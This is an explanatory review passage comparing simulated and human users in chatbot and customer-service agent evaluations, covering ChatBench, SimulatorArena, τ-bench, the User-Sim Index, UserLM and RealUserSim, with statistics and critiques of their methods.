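Chang and colleagues had people answer questions from MMLU, the exam for models mentioned earlier. They used 396 multiple-choice questions, of which 228 were in mathematics, 84 in physics and 84 on moral judgements. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with the help of a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could write whatever they liked. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some had to try each question themselves before opening the chat, while others could use it straight away.

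The researchers recruited 650 participants through Prolific for the main study. Together with two pilot studies of 100 and 60 people, it produced 7,336 conversations. The researchers also gave every question to each model alone, 50 times, in two main formats. In the usual exam format, the model may reply only with a letter. In the free format, it receives the question and options and can reply as it would in a chat.

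The exam format poorly predicted how accurate people were with the same model, missing by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. The free format missed by an average of 10. GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank, from 25 points when both models answered freely on their own to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they had tried the question first. A company that looked only at the models' own scores could pay for a large model whose advantage mostly disappears when people use it.

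Two opposite effects explain the smaller gap. One is that people sometimes kept the model from answering a question it could solve alone. In more than 300 conversations, participants working with GPT-4o submitted a wrong answer to a question that the model had solved in all 50 attempts alone. The model had given them the correct answer in only 36% of these cases, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. The participant's first message usually differed from the set question, often because it was vaguer or left out a detail needed for the calculation. This is the best evidence from real users for the problem that Laban and colleagues simulated.

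People also caught the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them. Participants who had first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. A simulator therefore has to reproduce people's ability to notice errors as well as their vague questions.

### Training a simulator on the conversations

Chang and colleagues first tried GPT-4o as the simulator, instructing it to act as a person who wants to answer the question. It wrote an opening message, continued the conversation, and then chose an option. They then trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. It learned to write the user's next message and, at the end, to choose the same answer as the user, right or wrong. (Later projects such as UserLM train a model for the user's role in general.) They used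 the other 159 questions for testing, simulating ten conversations per question with each tested model.

| Method | Correlation with people's accuracy, GPT-4o | Correlation with people's accuracy, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free format | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
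| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

The correlations show how well each method predicts which questions people will find easy or hard with a given chatbot. Before fine-tuning, the simulator predicted this less well than the model's own score did, so adding a simulated user had made the test worse. Its main fault was that it rarely made human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Fine-tuning raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26, but the gain over the model's own score, though substantial for GPT-4o, was small for Llama (0.65 against 0.61).

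Part of the remaining error comes from chance, because the study has fewer than ten human conversations on average for each question and chatbot. If people and simulated users both had a 70% chance of success on a question, and each group attempted it ten times, their observed success rates would still differ by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of 15 points therefore does not prove that the simulator is off by 15 points. The comparison between methods still holds, because the study measured them all against the same human results.

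### SimulatorArena: copying individual users

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tried to improve simulators by giving them better descriptions of the user, without further training. They first collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine models, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. Workers chose their own problem or topic. Before writing a document, they answered at least six questions about what they wanted in it, so that they would start with some ideas, as people usually do. The conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average. Afterwards, workers rated the model from 1 to 10 and either submitted their solution to the maths problem or rated the finished document.

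In 35% of cases where two workers brought the same maths problem to the same model, only one reached the correct answer. A simulator that always plays the same average student cannot reproduce this variation between users.

Dou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o extract a *user profile* from each real conversation. A profile can have three parts. The first covers what the user knows or wants, such as which mathematical concepts a student has mastered or how formal an email should be. The second describes the user's writing, including grammar and punctuation. The third describes how the user interacts, such as how often they ask for clarification, how they respond to suggestions and how long their messages are. To find traits for the profiles, the researchers showed GPT-4o pairs of real and simulated conversations and asked how they differed. The final lists contain 28 or 29 writing and interaction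 traits for each task.

The simulator then received one of these profiles and held its own conversation with the tested model, and a judge model rated the result. Simulated maths students averaged 90 words per message without a profile and 24 with the best one, while real students averaged 16. The simulators still used formal mathematical notation when told to avoid it, and they made too few grammar mistakes. Longer profiles also made them miss more of the instructions about interaction.

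### Agreement with the workers' ratings

To compare the judge model's ratings with the workers', Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of the nine models with three levels of maths difficulty or three types of document. They then calculated Spearman's ρ, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a group's two ranks and *n* is the number of groups. The scale reads like that of Kendall's τ.

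With profiles, ρ rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The maths values correspond to a typical group being about seven places away from its human rank without a profile and about five with one, compared with about eleven if the rankings were unrelated.

For maths, the best profile described only how the user interacted. Describing the user's writing made little difference on its own, as in the bicycle shop example, where copying customers' spelling did not correct how readily the simulated customers mentioned the broken buckle. For documents, where users supply more of the content, the full profile worked best.

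The judge model accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. When it rated the real maths conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the workers' ratings, so 0.77 is close to the most a simulator could have achieved with this judge.

The figures may also overstate the simulators' accuracy, because each profile came from the same conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to match. For example, a student with a confusing tutor might send short, irritated messages. The profile would record that style, the simulator would copy it, and the judge model might then give the new conversation a low rating partly because of the copied style. Using profiles from conversations with a different tutor would remove this advantage.

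The mix of models also made the document comparison easier. Workers gave similar ratings to every model except two small ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which did worse. If those two filled the bottom six of the 27 places in both rankings and the rest were ordered at random, ρ would still be about 0.52 on average. The score of 0.55 without profiles may therefore reflect little more than an ability to recognise the weakest models. The rise to 0.70 suggests some ability to order the rest, but less than a correlation of 0.70 would seem to imply.

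Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 models, and GPT-5 came first overall. Seventeen of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction quality in document writing. No people rated the newer models in these tasks, so nobody knows whether users would notice such small differences or rank the models in the same order.

A simulated conversation with a profile cost 9 cents for maths and 10 cents for documents, compared with $5.33 and $6.50 for a conversation with a worker. Dou and colleagues say simulation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. That figure excludes the roughly $10,000 they spent on real conversations, which supplied the profiles and were needed to check the simulator.

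### Which kind of agreement each design shows

| Design | Behavioural validity | Outcome validity | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues: pieces revealed turn by turn | Not compared with people | Not compared with people | Not compared with people |
| ChatBench: simulator fine-tuned on real conversations | Opening messages share more wording with people's than before fine-tuning | Correlation of 0.63 and 0.65 across questions; average error of 15 and 17 points | Only two models, so one pair to put in order |
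| SimulatorArena: simulator with user profiles | Messages much closer to human length, but still longer | Maths answers match people's right and wrong answers more often than without profiles | ρ of 0.77 and 0.70 across 27 groups |

ChatBench's correlations are not comparable with SimulatorArena's, although the numbers are similar. ChatBench predicts how often people get a particular question right, based on a handful of conversations per question. SimulatorArena predicts average ratings for groups of about 17 conversations, and averaging cancels out much of the chance variation. ChatBench is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how often users will fail, and its simulator is still far from reliable. SimulatorArena is more relevant to someone choosing between models of clearly different quality.

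Both simulators also relied on data that a developer with a new model would lack. ChatBench's simulator learned from conversations with the same two chatbots it later tested, and SimulatorArena's user profiles came from people who had already used the models being tested.

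## Customer service agents: τ-bench with simulated and human customers

A customer service agent is a model connected to a company's systems. Unlike the chatbots in ChatBench and SimulatorArena, which only talk, it can also cancel orders, change bookings and pay refunds, so its mistakes can cost money. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released the best-known test of them, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), in June 2024. τ-bench uses simulated customers, but in 2026 two research groups ran the same tasks with people as the customers.

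### One task from start to finish

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. For each task, the simulator receives instructions that the agent never sees. The agent receives the company's policy, along with tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders.

Seshadri and colleagues reproduce a typical retail task. The customer has received a keyboard and a thermostat and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

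The simulated customer opens by giving an email address and asking for both exchanges. The agent looks up the customer and the order, then searches the stock. If it finds and offers a clicky keyboard of the right size but without lighting, the customer should decline and ask to exchange only the thermostat. The agent then makes the exchange, the customer ends the conversation, and the software compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In this case, the two match only if the agent has exchanged the thermostat for the right model and changed nothing else. If a task also requires the agent to tell the customer something, such as the size of a refund, the software searches the agent's messages for that text. The agent scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

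A single wrong entry is therefore enough to fail. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated the steps that change the database from those that only read it. Each additional mistake in a database-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 96% on retail tasks and up to 92% on airline tasks. A 96% cut in the odds turns a 50% chance of success into about 4%.

When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. It solved only about 25% of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every retail task, it would have solved about 2% of them all eight times, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

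### Faulty tasks and faulty customers

In some tasks, the correct outcome is that nothing changes, for instance because the policy forbids the refund the customer wants, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested a program that ended every conversation immediately in their audit *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, a higher airline score than GPT-4o had achieved.

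Other tasks have the wrong expected solution. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In some, the expected solution breaks the airline's own policy, for example by cancelling a flight when the policy forbids it. Others are ambiguous, or ask for changes to flights on dates that have already passed. Princeton HAL now also offers a version with only the remaining 26 tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement explains that Sierra has since corrected many tasks, using an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others.

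The simulated customer can also make mistakes. For *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. The customer made errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Most were harmless, but in 13% of airline and 12% of retail conversations the customer made the task impossible, for example by asking for something that contradicted its goal. With that simulator, even a perfect agent would fail about one retail task in eight.

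The new test added a telephone company whose customers have tools. The simulator controls an imitation phone, on which it can switch off airplane mode or read the status bar when the agent asks. Because the phone supplies the facts, the simulator has less to make up, and the share of conversations with simulator errors fell to 16%. In 6% of conversations, the errors made the task impossible. Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone directly, with no customer. Compared with that setup, success rates when the agent had to guide a customer were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini.

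Sierra reports that leading models now routinely solve more than 80% of the airline, retail and telephone tasks, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the test as saturated. Simulator errors might account for a good part of the remaining failures, although newer simulators may make fewer of them. A simulator can follow its instructions correctly and still be an unrealistic customer, and testing its realism requires people.

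### The same shop with customers from four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. Over three runs of all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched to a newer simulator between two tests could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent. The success rate may be higher with Sonnet 4.5 because it is a more capable customer or because its training data included the tasks.

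To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three tasks from each of the six groups. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these 18 tasks with the same agent. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do.

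With the US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations. To compare this with the simulated results, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An invented example with three levels shows how it works.

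| Level | Share of human conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Easy | 20% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points, even though the overall success rate is 46% with both kinds of user. Success rates with simulated users are 15 points too low on hard tasks and 15 points too high on medium ones, so the errors cancel out in the overall average but add up in the calibration error.

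For the US participants it came to 15.1 points. The two largest gaps were at the hardest level and the fourth level. At the hardest level, people succeeded 30.8% of the time and simulated users never did. At the fourth, people succeeded 39.0% of the time and simulated users 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult ones look easier.

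### How sorting the tasks affects the result

The simulated success rates in this calculation come from the same five runs that were used to sort the tasks into levels. The published average for the two largest gaps, 25.9 points, is the average of |30.8 − 0| and |39.0 − 60|, where 0 and 60 are the simulated success rates that define the two levels. The overall simulated rate of 50.0% for the 18 tasks also follows from choosing three tasks from each level.

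This creates a problem known as regression to the mean. A task with a 20% chance of success with simulated users will fail all five attempts about a third of the time, but another five attempts would probably include a success. Tasks picked because they always failed should therefore do better on a second try, and tasks picked because they always succeeded should do worse. The participants' conversations were that second try, so they would have produced some of the same pattern even if people had behaved exactly like the simulator.

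The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' real success rates are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with *k* successes in five attempts has an expected real rate of (*k* + 1)/7. The expected rates for the six levels are then 14%, 29%, 43%, 57%, 71% and 86%, but the study used 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average gap is 8.6 points. Because each level has only three tasks, chance differences between tasks would raise the expected calibration error to about 11 points. A spread chosen to fit GPT-4o's original retail results (61% on one attempt, 25% on all eight) gives an expected error of about 10 points. A simulator that matched people perfectly would therefore have scored around 10 or 11, compared with the measured 15.1.

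Regression to the mean weakens the finding about hard tasks most. Assuming an even spread, it explains nearly half of the 30.8-point gap at the hardest level. It explains almost none of the gap at the fourth level, where the expected success rate is 57% and the rate with human customers was 39%. This suggests that the simulator was too easy a customer, though the evidence comes from three tasks.

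Seshadri and colleagues also repeated the simulated runs with an instruction to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the changed prompt, but chance alone could have caused many of the moves. If a task has a 50% chance of success, two sets of five attempts will produce different scores about three-quarters of the time. They then re-sorted the tasks by the new results, which brought back the same problem. Keeping the tasks at their original levels and doing new simulated runs would avoid it.

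### Dialect, age and country

Comparisons between groups of people do not depend on the simulator, so regression to the mean does not affect them. In the United States, the researchers recruited White participants who mostly speak Standard American English and Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants from other countries were all aged 18 to 34.

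| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

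The agent succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap grew with age, from 8 points among participants under 35 to 19 among those over 55. But the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its 33.4% success rate is uncertain by at least 10 points in either direction.

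The cause is unclear. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length and asked questions about equally often. The agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details when it served AAVE speakers (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%). It may have interpreted their messages less accurately. But the groups differed in race as well as dialect, and everyone worked from instructions in standard English, so the study cannot isolate the effect of dialect.

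By the previous calculation, even a perfect simulator would have had a calibration error close to the 11.7 points measured for speakers of Standard American English. The error for AAVE speakers, 20.3 points, is well above that. The study's evidence that simulated users mispredict real outcomes is therefore much stronger for AAVE speakers.

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues tried to improve the simulator by giving it a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. These shifts may also be due to chance, since so many tasks change level from one set of runs to the next.

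Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged that the customer alone was at fault in 62% of those with people and 40% of those with a simulator. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might overlook misunderstandings with customers. Some of the human errors probably come from the experiment, though, because participants were following instructions they had been given and could forget a detail such as the keyboard's lighting, whereas a real customer knows which keyboard they want.

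### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used all 165 retail and airline tasks. Each of three separate groups of US participants, 451 people in total, attempted every task once, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. The margin of error for the 495 human conversations is about 4 points, so chance does not explain the 14-point gap. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and most of the simulators came closer to the human rate.

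The researchers describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" and found four differences in behaviour:

- **Style.** People often write very short messages. Of their messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%.
- **Information.** Simulators supply more details, and supply them earlier. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. A person sent only the name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave both in full sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three.
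- **Clarification.** Some simulators hedge too much and others too little. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate. UserLM, a model trained to imitate users, did so in 3.0%.
- **Reactions to problems.** People complain, repeat themselves or flatly say no. Simulators more often apologise and propose something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

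These differences in behaviour may well have caused the difference in success, but the study did not test this by changing one behaviour at a time. This explanation would fit Laban and colleagues' experiment, in which models also did worse when information arrived in pieces. A low success rate is not evidence that simulated customers are realistic either. Four models trained to act like people or users, including UserLM and HumanLM, brought the agent's success below the human level, and Zhou and colleagues think this was because they could not follow the task instructions.

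The human figure may be somewhat too high. A judge model removed conversations in which participants played their role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had approved. If it tended to reject messier conversations, the remaining participants would be easier to serve than a company's real customers.

### What the database check and the customer each miss

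After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers had little relation to τ-bench's automatic score, which depends on whether the database is correct. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and said the task had failed or was only partly complete in a third of those it marked as successes.

Customers and τ-bench can disagree without either being wrong, because they judge different things. A customer cannot see the database, so they may leave happy after the agent charges the wrong card or pays a refund that the policy forbids. A customer may also reasonably feel that a correct refusal did not solve their problem, and τ-bench gave full marks to 81% of the conversations that participants described as refusals on policy grounds. Some of the disagreement must also come from the faulty answers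 that auditors found. A company needs both measurements because it has to get its records right and keep its customers.

Zhou and colleagues also asked language models to fill in the survey, which would have made the participants' ratings unnecessary if the two had matched. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-point scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

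### Putting the two studies together

In both studies the agent did worse with people than with a typical simulated customer. The difference looks smaller in Seshadri and colleagues' study, where the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people and 50.0% with simulated customers, partly because of how they chose the tasks. The agent always failed a sixth of their tasks with simulated customers, so it could not do worse with people on those. In the full set of retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded with simulated customers about two-thirds of the time, so easier tasks make up a larger share. On easier tasks, the agent tends to do worse with people than with the simulator.

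Zhou and colleagues also calculated calibration errors, largely avoiding regression to the mean by sorting the tasks by their average success rate across all the simulators, so that luck in any one simulator's runs hardly affected the levels. The median error was 12.3 points, and GPT-4o's was 9.6. The error between groups of people was 8.1. By this measure, the better simulators predicted success rates almost as well as another group of people did, even though none of the simulators wrote like a person.

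Zhou and colleagues call simulators too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues found similar average message lengths, with 13.4 words per turn for simulated users and between 11 and 15 for the various groups of people. Both findings can be true. A customer who alternates between "ok" and a long explanation can average the same length as one who always writes 13 words, but gives the agent a different kind of conversation.

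Neither study measured rank agreement, because people used only one agent in each. The studies therefore don't show whether simulated customers would put several agents in the right order, which the natural-sounding simulator in the bicycle shop example failed to do. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the order holds.

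### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a single score for each simulator, the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The four *D* scores cover the four kinds of behaviour. ECE is the calibration error as a fraction, and Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. Each *D* score is an average over several simple counts, such as words per message or the share of messages containing "please" or a similar word. For each count, the researchers compare the simulator's average *M* with the human average *H*:

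score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3 = 48. Equal averages give 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had *D* scores of 45.1, 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6, a calibration error of 0.119 and an Eval score of 74.3. Its index is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3)/6 = 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups with one another.

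A simulator with a high index can still predict success rates poorly. The five simulators with the lowest calibration errors had an average index of 64.7, slightly below the average of 66.1 for all 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error, 8.1 points, but an index of only 60.3, while GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 and an error of 17.2 points. For estimating how often an agent will succeed, it is better to judge a simulator by its calibration error alone. Zhou and colleagues also advise reporting the index's parts separately.

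### An attempt to fix the simulator with a better prompt

The researchers tried to reduce the known differences between simulators and people by instructing one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested these instructions on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
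|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulator became less polite and held back a little more information, as instructed, but it also became twice as hesitant as people and showed less emotion than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

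The fall in the index exaggerates the damage, because more than half of the fall comes from the score for reactions to problems, which depends on rare events. Emotional messages dropped from about one in 77 to one in 143, which cut the score for that count from 100 to 70. The formula uses only the ratio of the two averages, so a difference between 1% and 2% of messages lowers the score as much as one between 20% and 40%. The higher calibration error is a more serious sign, although 50 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. Listing the differences in a prompt was clearly not enough, though other prompts might still work.

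### How a simple program could score well

The behavioural part of the index compares averages and does not check whether a message makes sense as a reply. A short program could exploit this without a language model by sending stock messages ("ok", "maybe", "are you sure?", "thanks", an invented order number), each as often as people send messages of that type, regardless of what the agent had just written.

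The three groups of people averaged 91.7 on the four behavioural scores, losing 8.3 points because they differed from one another. A program that aimed for the middle value of the three groups on every count would on average be half as far from each group as the groups are from each other. Under the formulas, it would lose about half as many points and score about 96, higher than people do.

Such a customer would be useless for testing an agent. If the agent failed every task, the calibration error would equal the human success rate, 0.636, so calibration would contribute 36.4 points to the sum. If the program's survey answers were also as far from people's as those of the worst simulator (an Eval score of 61.6), its index would be (4 × 96 + 36.4 + 61.6)/6 = 80, which would rank it above all 31 language models.

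None of those models was built to score well on the index, so its counts are still reasonable evidence of how they differ from people. The counts would stop being good evidence once developers started to train or select simulators by them. For example, a developer could raise a simulator's score for style by deleting every long dash from its messages, without changing how hard the agent's job is. A more robust test would compare what customers do in a given situation, such as by giving people and simulators the same conversation up to the point where the agent makes a mistake and counting how many notice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measure reactions to problems over all messages, without checking that the agent had made an error.

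## Models trained to imitate users

A model such as GPT-4o is unnatural in the role of a customer partly because its developer trained it to help users rather than imitate them. Developers start from a *base model*, which has learned to continue text of every kind, much of it written by people. They then train it to be an assistant that answers fully and politely, and instructing it to play a user does not undo that training. Chatbot users, by contrast, tend to type as little as they can and leave out details.

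*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a model playing a user goes back to acting as an assistant. Simulated users asked a quiz question with several possible answers, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role 80% of the time, so a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

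### UserLM: learning the user's side of the conversation

Naous and colleagues therefore trained a simulator, UserLM-8b, from a base model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Developers usually train a model to predict the assistant's replies in such conversations, but UserLM-8b learned to predict the user's messages. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, also argues that base models are the right starting point for simulators.

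GPT-4o first summarised each of about 344,000 conversations as a broad goal. The researchers kept details out of the goals because a simulator that has them all merely repeats them. UserLM then learned to write the user's next message from the goal and the conversation up to that point. After the assistant's last reply, the correct output was a marker that ends the conversation, so a conversation with three user messages provided four training examples.

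One measure of success is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the *N* word pieces *x*₁, …, *x*_N in real users' messages:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely word pieces. UserLM-8b scored 7.4 on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations with people from 75 countries, while the best model without this kind of training scored 20.8.

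The researchers also ran six tests of behaviour, including the quiz test.

| Test | People | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o acting as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| Overlap in wording with the stated goal | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (0–100) | – | 64 | 1 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 80% | 3% |
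| Stays in the user's role | – | 94% | 39% |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else | – | 95% | 71% |

UserLM is much closer to people on every measure that has a human figure. The last two rows have none, and people do sometimes accept a change of subject, so 95% could be unrealistically high. The detector result calls for caution too, because Naous and colleagues note that such detectors mainly recognise the style of assistants. A message can therefore pass by not sounding like an assistant, even if it isn't much like a person's.

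### Does a harder user mean a more realistic one?

Naous and colleagues then used UserLM to simulate users in 65 maths and programming tasks, splitting up the requests with a method developed by Laban and colleagues. The tested model, GPT-4o, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate.

No people attempted these tasks with GPT-4o, so the experiment cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. Some of the fall may come from UserLM's own mistakes. It added demands that were not in the task 44% of the time, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the user. In one case it required a function to be named "rabbit", and in others it forbade standard programming commands. Real users also change their minds, but the assistant is scored on the original task, so it could lose marks by following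 an invented demand. UserLM also passed on less of the information in the task (77%, against 85% for GPT-4o), although some of what it left out was unnecessary.

In the τ-bench study, UserLM scored low on the User-Sim Index, and the agent did worse with it than with people. UserLM had trouble with the task instructions, perhaps because it was trained on broad goals, while a τ-bench customer has to remember an order number, two exchanges and what to do if the preferred keyboard is out of stock.

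The two studies are compatible, because UserLM can write like a typical chatbot user and still be unreliable at carrying out a detailed task. On τ-bench, the success rate with people was between the rates with UserLM and GPT-4o, but a developer who tests an agent with both can't be sure this will hold for other tasks. Naous and colleagues recommend simulation for finding flaws that affect users in general, and real people for specialist subjects and particular groups.

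### RealUserSim: profiles of real people

A simulator that follows instructions well may only need better instructions. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept ordinary assistant models as simulators and gave them descriptions of how real people write. GPT-4o produced profiles of 7,275 users from their WildChat conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, with examples from the user's messages to show how strongly to apply them. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, with the example "there are there are huge differences".

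To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o replay the user's part in 600 real conversations, first with only the task and then with the user's profile as well. A judge model checked whether each simulated conversation matched the real one on five dimensions. Adding the profile raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

These averages include knowledge of the subject, which matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions (personality, writing style, how users share information, and pacing), the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so two-thirds of the comparisons still failed. Writing style remained the hardest to match, at 26%, because GPT-4o had trouble writing messily even when told to.

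The test also gave the simulator some help, because most profiles drew at least partly on the conversation it then had to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations of that conversation from the profiles but kept the commands based on it. Only 70 of the 600 cases needed no such edits. SimulatorArena's profiles had a similar weakness.

Profiles can also only represent people who appear in the data. WildChat's users are mostly young, and RealUserSim has just 38 profiles of people aged 55 or over. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a way to generate new profiles by converting users' conversations into learned numerical representations, sampling new points from their range, and translating those points into commands. This adds variety, but it cannot supply reliable information about groups that the training data barely covers.

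### Exaggerated instructions

Zhu and colleagues also examined the older practice of writing a customer's personality by hand. Some τ-bench tasks contain instructions such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions in which the customer sobbed and choked back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. Two developers who use the same instructions but different simulators may therefore be testing their agents with very different customers.

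The researchers measured how these directions affected the agent, GPT-4.1, with six different simulators. The table shows its average success rates.

| Customer's instructions | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Task with hand-written directions | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Task only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Task with a real user's profile | 45.1% | 64.9% |

Zhu and colleagues call the simulators with profiles a realistic stress test because these simulators lowered success by about three percentage points. But in retail, the overacting customers were even harder to serve, so the drop alone is weak evidence of realism.

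The effect of adding profiles also varied widely between simulators. In retail, the biggest drop was 15.5 points, with gpt-oss-20b as the customer. The researchers say that this model ignores the system message, the part of its instructions that contained the profile. If so, the profile can't have caused the drop by changing how the customer behaved. Without that model, the average drop shrinks to 1.1 points in retail but grows to 5.3 in airline.

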